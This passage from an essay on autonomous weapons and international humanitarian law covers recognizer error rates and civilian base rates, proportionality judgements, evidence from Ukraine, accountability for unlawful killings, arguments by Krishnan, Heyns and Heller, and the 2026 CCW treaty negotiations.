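| Civilians among those flagged | 68% | 0.2% |

The recognizer is equally accurate in both places, but about two thirds of the people it flags in the village are civilians, compared with almost none on the front line. Civilians so outnumber fighters in the village that 2% of the civilians is more people than 95% of the fighters. A commander who knew these figures could not reasonably treat a flag in the village as enough to justify an attack, since the person flagged is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. To reduce the civilian share of people flagged in the village to 5%, the recognizer would have to flag only about one civilian in 2,000, instead of one in 50.

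A manufacturer's claim of "95% accuracy" is therefore little help in judging whether an army can lawfully use the weapon. Lawyers also need to know how often it flags civilians and how many civilians will be in front of it. For the same reason, limiting where the weapon searches can improve distinction more than a better camera can. Schmitt's example is sending a drone ahead to narrow down where the enemy is. If that reduced the village search to one compound with the same 10 fighters and only 20 civilians, the civilian share of those flagged would fall from 68% to about 4%.

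A second sensor could achieve much the same. If the weapon fired only when two recognizers agreed, each with the error rates above, the civilian share in the whole village would also be about 4%. But this works only if they make their mistakes independently, and a farmer carrying a long tool might look armed to both. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so an army may have to use a second sensor if it has one and can practicably use it.

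Error rates would also change in real use. Insurgents who learned which signs the recognizer used would hide them, as Krishnan predicted, and the 95% would fall. They might also move among civilians who happen to show the same signs. Sharkey and Suchman point out that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, because the Protocol defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants. States also disagree about what counts as taking a direct part in the fighting, for which civilians lose their protection. Someone therefore has to decide who in the test images counts as a fighter before engineers can measure how many fighters a recognizer finds.

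### The judgement in proportionality

Armed forces already use a calculation for part of the proportionality test. Schmitt describes the American "collateral damage estimate methodology", which planners use to predict how many civilians an attack is likely to harm. They consider the precision of the weapon, the size of its blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely people are to be inside. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not make such estimates about as reliably, because the existing method depends heavily on algorithms.

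The officer who approves the attack must still compare the expected harm with the military advantage, because the estimate of harm alone does not determine whether the attack is lawful. Schmitt gives the example of an attack on a command post that is likely to kill five civilians. Destroying the post may cripple the enemy's defence early in a war, but achieve very little when the enemy is already close to defeat. The attack may therefore be proportionate only in the first case, even though the expected number of deaths is the same in both.

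Even a perfect recognition system could count five civilians in a building without being able to determine whether killing them would be excessive. Engineers could not measure its error rate on that question, because there are no agreed correct answers about how many civilian deaths an attack on a command post would justify. They could measure how often a machine agrees with experienced commanders, which would be useful, but those commanders may themselves disagree or be wrong.

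Schmitt proposes that humans make the value judgement before the mission, by setting a very cautious limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank. Software could then raise the limit somewhat if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was driving towards the front or away from it. He thought it unlikely that machines would soon judge military advantage well by themselves. In this proposal he accepts much of what Human Rights Watch says about human judgement, but allows humans to exercise that judgement before launch.

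A limit set before launch is less reliable the more the situation can change afterward. One set an hour earlier may still be sound for an attack on tanks in open country, but for an attack on a leader in a city it may be wrong within minutes, for example if the enemy has begun to surrender. Schmitt notes that a human who sends a weapon into a situation where its attacks are likely to cause excessive harm has personally violated the proportionality rule, even if the machine chose the targets.

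### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence from combat comes from Ukraine. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones, and that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has cautioned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. Vasyl Martyshchenko, in the Ukrainian-language report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), quotes a description of software that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the drone's pilot may not see it at all. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI helps drones and missiles recognize targets and correct course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

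This evidence weakens the broadest version of Krishnan's doubt about perception, because machines can now find some military targets in a real war, sometimes before a human does. It is much less relevant to his example of an insurgent among civilians. Spotting an object from a kilometre away shows that a machine can detect it, but distinction also depends on what the object is and what the people around it are doing. Parts of the front in Ukraine resemble the right-hand column of the table, where nearly everyone in view is a fighter, so a drone could perform well there and still be unfit for use in a village.

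*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 unmanned or AI-enabled military systems, 14 of them deployed. They include the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has some autonomous targeting. Deployment shows that an army finds a system useful, but it doesn't show that the system rarely hits civilians. There is little public data on how often such weapons mistake civilians for fighters, so nobody outside the armed forces can fill in the table above with real numbers for the Lancet or its Ukrainian rivals.

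Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain more about how recognition fails. They describe "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data, including changes that a human would consider irrelevant. A model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even if engineers train a weapon on many landscapes, it may become worse in the tropics without anyone noticing if they test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Their case for new regulation rests on known weaknesses of machine learning, so it does not show how often these failures happen in combat. But brittleness is the closest modern equivalent to the faulty behaviour that Krishnan expected from the frame problem, and because of it, an error rate measured on one battlefield may not hold on the next.

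Researchers have also begun to test language models, which might advise commanders on what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* presents a benchmark that separately counts how often such models choose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. It tests decisions about targets, not the recognition of people in images, so it has little bearing on Krishnan's example of the insurgent. Choosing a purely civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, but a power station that supplies both an army base and a hospital may be a military objective. If it is, someone must still decide whether cutting off the base's power justifies the danger to the patients.

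## Is existing law enough, or are new limits needed?

Krishnan suspected that existing law would not limit the use of autonomous weapons once armies had them. He feared that military necessity, a principle that normally limits the use of force, would become a reason to use them. He also had separate doubts about whether machines could recognize civilians.

### The argument from military necessity

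Human Rights Watch quotes the argument from pages 91 and 92 of Krishnan's book. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. New technology changes what an army needs to do to win.
2. Autonomous weapons "could prove far superior to any other type of weapon".
3. Once armies have widely introduced them, using them therefore "becomes a matter of military necessity".
4. If every army reasons this way, machines will dominate war, which Krishnan believed could have "disastrous consequences".
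5. States may therefore have to restrict the weapons, or even prohibit them, "from the beginning".

A weapon's superiority is not enough to establish military necessity under the law. Nor can necessity excuse an army for breaking another rule with the weapon, however good it is.

The argument works better as a prediction about how the rules will loosen. Attackers need only do what is "feasible" to verify their targets, and if enemy drones arrive within seconds, a commander can say that no person has time to check each one. The rule itself then requires less, so the commander does not need to use necessity to excuse a breach. Kerr and Szilagyi (2019), in *Asleep at the switch*, call killer robots a "force multiplier of military necessity", but they reject the common assumption that armies are bound to adopt them.

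The history of submarines supports Krishnan's fear. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting the ship's passengers and crew somewhere safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell, and during the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the rule in some waters. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but did not base his sentence on those breaches because the British and Americans had done much the same.

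States have had more success banning weapons they could do without. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and few generals thought they needed them. If autonomous weapons are far superior, they will be much harder to ban, which is why Krishnan wanted states to act early. The chance to act early has largely passed. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) reports that the United States spent $18 billion on research into unmanned systems between 2016 and 2020, and both sides in Ukraine now use AI-powered drones.

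Krishnan later became less sure that the weapons would be superior. In his 2013 essay for E-International Relations, he thought machines following fixed rules had little chance of successfully attacking a well-armed state. He also doubted that any army would want a machine clever enough to question its orders. He expected armies to combine soldiers with robots of limited autonomy, for example by having a fighter pilot direct drones that fly ahead of the aircraft. If he was right, necessity would push armies towards such teams rather than the complete automation of war.

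### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

Another argument for new limits is that a machine might kill unlawfully and no one could be punished for it. On page 105, Krishnan called it "nonsensical" to hold the robot itself responsible, at least for robots of his own day or the next 10 to 20 years, because they would be "too dumb to possess anything like intentionality". He thought this might change in the more distant future. He does not say in this passage whom he would hold responsible in the meantime.

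Human Rights Watch replied that if a court had a guilty robot destroyed or reprogrammed, this would hardly satisfy the victims and would not deter other robots unless they understood the threat. It also cites page 43 of Krishnan's book for the point that fully autonomous weapons operate without human supervision, and infers that punishing people would not change how the robots behave. This inference is weak because someone who fears prison may test a weapon more carefully or decide not to launch it.

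Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The rule is hard to apply to machines because nobody can punish a machine, and a commander may be unable to stop one after launch. But Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander who recklessly deployed a weapon despite knowing the danger to civilians would probably be liable. Schmitt notes that such a commander may also have personally broken the proportionality rule.

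Human Rights Watch argues that programmers would be guilty only if they caused the unlawful act intentionally, because the Protocol defines its grave breaches as acts committed "wilfully". In its commentary, the ICRC reads this word more broadly, to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and generally requires intent and knowledge. A programmer who ignored test results showing that the software fired on ambulances might therefore be guilty under the ICRC's reading but not under the statute.

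Victims could sue the manufacturer of a defective weapon. Human Rights Watch thought this unrealistic for people left poor or homeless by war, who would usually have to sue in a foreign court. American law also generally shields military contractors from liability for designs the government approved, provided that the product matched the design and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988.

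Article 91 of the Protocol makes each side in a war responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. But victims rarely have a court in which to claim the money, and a state can argue that an honest mistake violated no rule. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, without admitting liability. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a crime.

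Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for an army truck and kills 30 passengers. If tests had shown that the drone often made this mistake and the commander knew it, the commander may be guilty of a crime. If the tests were good and the commander followed every restriction, probably nobody is. The same would be true if a careful pilot had made the mistake, since not every civilian death is a crime under IHL. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests. It is most serious when many people each contributed a little and none of them was reckless, such as an engineer who chose the training data, an official who approved the tests and an officer who drew the search area.

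Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary, argues in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that states should keep the weapons legal and hold people accountable for indiscriminate attacks "regardless of the tools they employ". He concedes that lawyers would need to work out who in the chain of control is to blame. His proposal depends on that work and on states prosecuting their own officers, which they are often unwilling to do.

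### Krishnan's proposals

In 2013 Krishnan thought the main danger came from governments. A government facing defeat might remove the ethical safeguards from its robots, and a criminal government might turn them on its own people, because robots would carry out a massacre without hesitation. He also imagined police drones circling over cities, authorized to stun or kill anyone on a watch list. He proposed international limits on autonomous weapons, especially on offensive uses and uses outside war zones, such as policing and domestic counterterrorism.

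IHL applies only in armed conflict, so it cannot limit police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime. Human rights law covers policing, and it generally allows police to kill only as a last resort against a threat to life. A drone that killed people because their names were on a list would already violate that rule. But the CCW deals with weapons of war, so even a successful treaty there might not cover police use, which worried Krishnan most.

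A limit on only offensive weapons would be hard to write. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules on attacks apply equally to both. A defending army's drone that hunts an invader's tanks behind the front seeks out its targets as an offensive weapon would. Krishnan tolerated defensive systems because they usually operate where there are few civilians, such as closed borders and the high seas. A treaty could address the risk to civilians directly by limiting where a weapon may search, for how long and for what kinds of target.

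Krishnan went further in his 2021 chapter *Enforced Transparency*, which calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, safety and design standards for AI, and measures to make AI research more open so that states would trust one another. He compared autonomous weapons that use deep learning (training large neural networks on data) to biological weapons, because both are potentially unpredictable and uncontrollable. In 2013 he had warned that learning machines would be hard to control but called "the human factor" the core of the danger, whereas by 2021 he was treating the nature of the weapon as a danger in itself.

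The comparison with germs is only partly convincing. An infectious disease can spread to people nobody attacked, while a drone whose battery lasts 40 minutes can do only limited damage. The comparison is more convincing for large swarms, or for software that copies itself from one network to another.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also shows how hard such a ban is to police. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. Its members later agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not send them regularly. This may explain why Krishnan wanted transparency to be "enforced". The think tank CNAS (2022) explains that states would resist because openness that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses in their own forces. This is a particular risk with targeting software, which is easier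 to fool once an enemy knows how it works.

### Heyns on life and dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, examined autonomous weapons as a threat to the right to life in his 2013 UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He called on states to adopt moratoria on developing and using them until they had agreed internationally on how to deal with them. He warned the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). The debate that followed on 30 May 2013 was the first among states in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

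By 2017 Heyns had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban on full autonomy. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he asks whether machines can choose targets as well as people, and whether they should be allowed to, even if they can. He accepts that machines need not be perfect and might one day save many lives, partly because, as Arkin argued, they would not shoot out of fear. Commanders might even have a duty to use technology that improves targeting, as long as humans keep control of it.

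Heyns nevertheless argues that fully autonomous killing is wrong even when the target is lawful. Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" killing, and following the philosopher Peter Asaro, he considers a killing arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it. The programmer or commander decides in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which the weapon will fire. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which a legislature sets for everyone convicted of a certain crime and which the judge must impose without considering the individual case.

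Krishnan also argues from human dignity that a person whom an algorithm selects becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Humans sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, but a machine programmed to use all the force the law allows would not. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler held his fire when he found a badly damaged American bomber and escorted it to safety.

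The comparison with the death penalty has a weakness, because a condemned prisoner is already in custody and an enemy soldier is not. As Heyns acknowledges, IHL lets commanders target people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat. A gunner who shells a distant trench does not consider the soldiers in it as individuals. If dignity requires individual consideration, much of ordinary warfare violates it too. Heyns replies that weapons controlled by humans leave some hope of mercy, but for the soldiers in the trench that hope is very small.

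Heyns also relies on a 2006 decision of the German Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that shooting it down would violate the innocent passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects, but that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers would not violate theirs. The decision therefore supports his argument more strongly for civilians killed incidentally in an attack than for soldiers who are lawful targets.

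Heyns is less strict in practice than his principle suggests. He allows autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the British organization Article 36. One of his examples is a weapon that enters a building soon after launch and kills only a commander identified by a human, sparing civilians a bomb would have killed. He also says that a human who sends a weapon to a place without civilians has already made the important decisions. Schmitt would allow the same uses. But his reading of IHL would also permit a machine that chooses its own human targets in a city, if it does so better than soldiers, and Heyns would forbid this.

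Heyns does not think existing law is enough. He writes that even if each attack were lawful by itself, people might gradually lose control over how wars are fought, and that only "a new legal norm" could prevent this. He compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines, which an army could sometimes use lawfully but which are so easy to misuse that a general ban is justified.

### The case for adapting existing law

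Anderson and Waxman argue against a ban in a 2013 paper subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". They expect engineers to automate weapons gradually, starting with navigation, then tracking, then the choice among targets, so that no obvious line separates a permitted weapon from a forbidden one. They also fear that a ban would deny civilians the protection that more accurate weapons could offer, and that the least scrupulous states would ignore it. They would rather have states develop common standards from the existing rules, through their weapons reviews, military manuals and declared policies.

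This approach lets armies begin without waiting for a treaty. But it relies heavily on states that keep their reviews secret, and it offers little protection against the pressure Krishnan described. A government can abandon a standard it set for itself as soon as it starts losing a war. It can also leave a treaty, but most treaties require notice, and a withdrawal is public.

In his 2023 article, *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm. He draws on psychological research to show how often fatigue, fear and bias distort real soldiers' decisions. If he is right, keeping a human in charge of an attack may not protect civilians as well as its supporters assume.

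Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to Heller in 2025, accusing him of "technophilic reason". His approach risks replacing one unfair comparison with another. Psychologists have studied real people under stress for decades, but almost nobody outside the armed forces knows how often autonomous weapons hit civilians. Humans also choose the training data, set the acceptable level of doubt and decide where to send the weapon, so their biases can shape an attack before it starts.

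Heller's argument is still a serious one against anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because the weapons make mistakes, since that objection would disappear if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But Heller's argument does not refute Heyns, who would forbid full autonomy even then. A critic of Heyns must show either that human deliberation about killing has no value of its own or that its value is too small to justify the extra deaths.

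### The treaty talks

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. By 2025 the group was working on a two-part draft. States would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and would keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. The second part is close to what Heyns wanted, although "context-appropriate" leaves much for each army to decide.

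The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) writes that the two countries weakened the expert group's report in September 2026 before it was adopted. Two months later, CCW members met in Geneva for a review conference, which had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the proposal's leaders. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that IHL already covers these weapons.

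Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

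The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Thöni is right that states have agreed for the first time to produce a text, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding version.

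The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block it. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025 the Assembly's committee on disarmament approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States joining Russia in opposing it. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can also launch treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could fail to include the states best able to build them.
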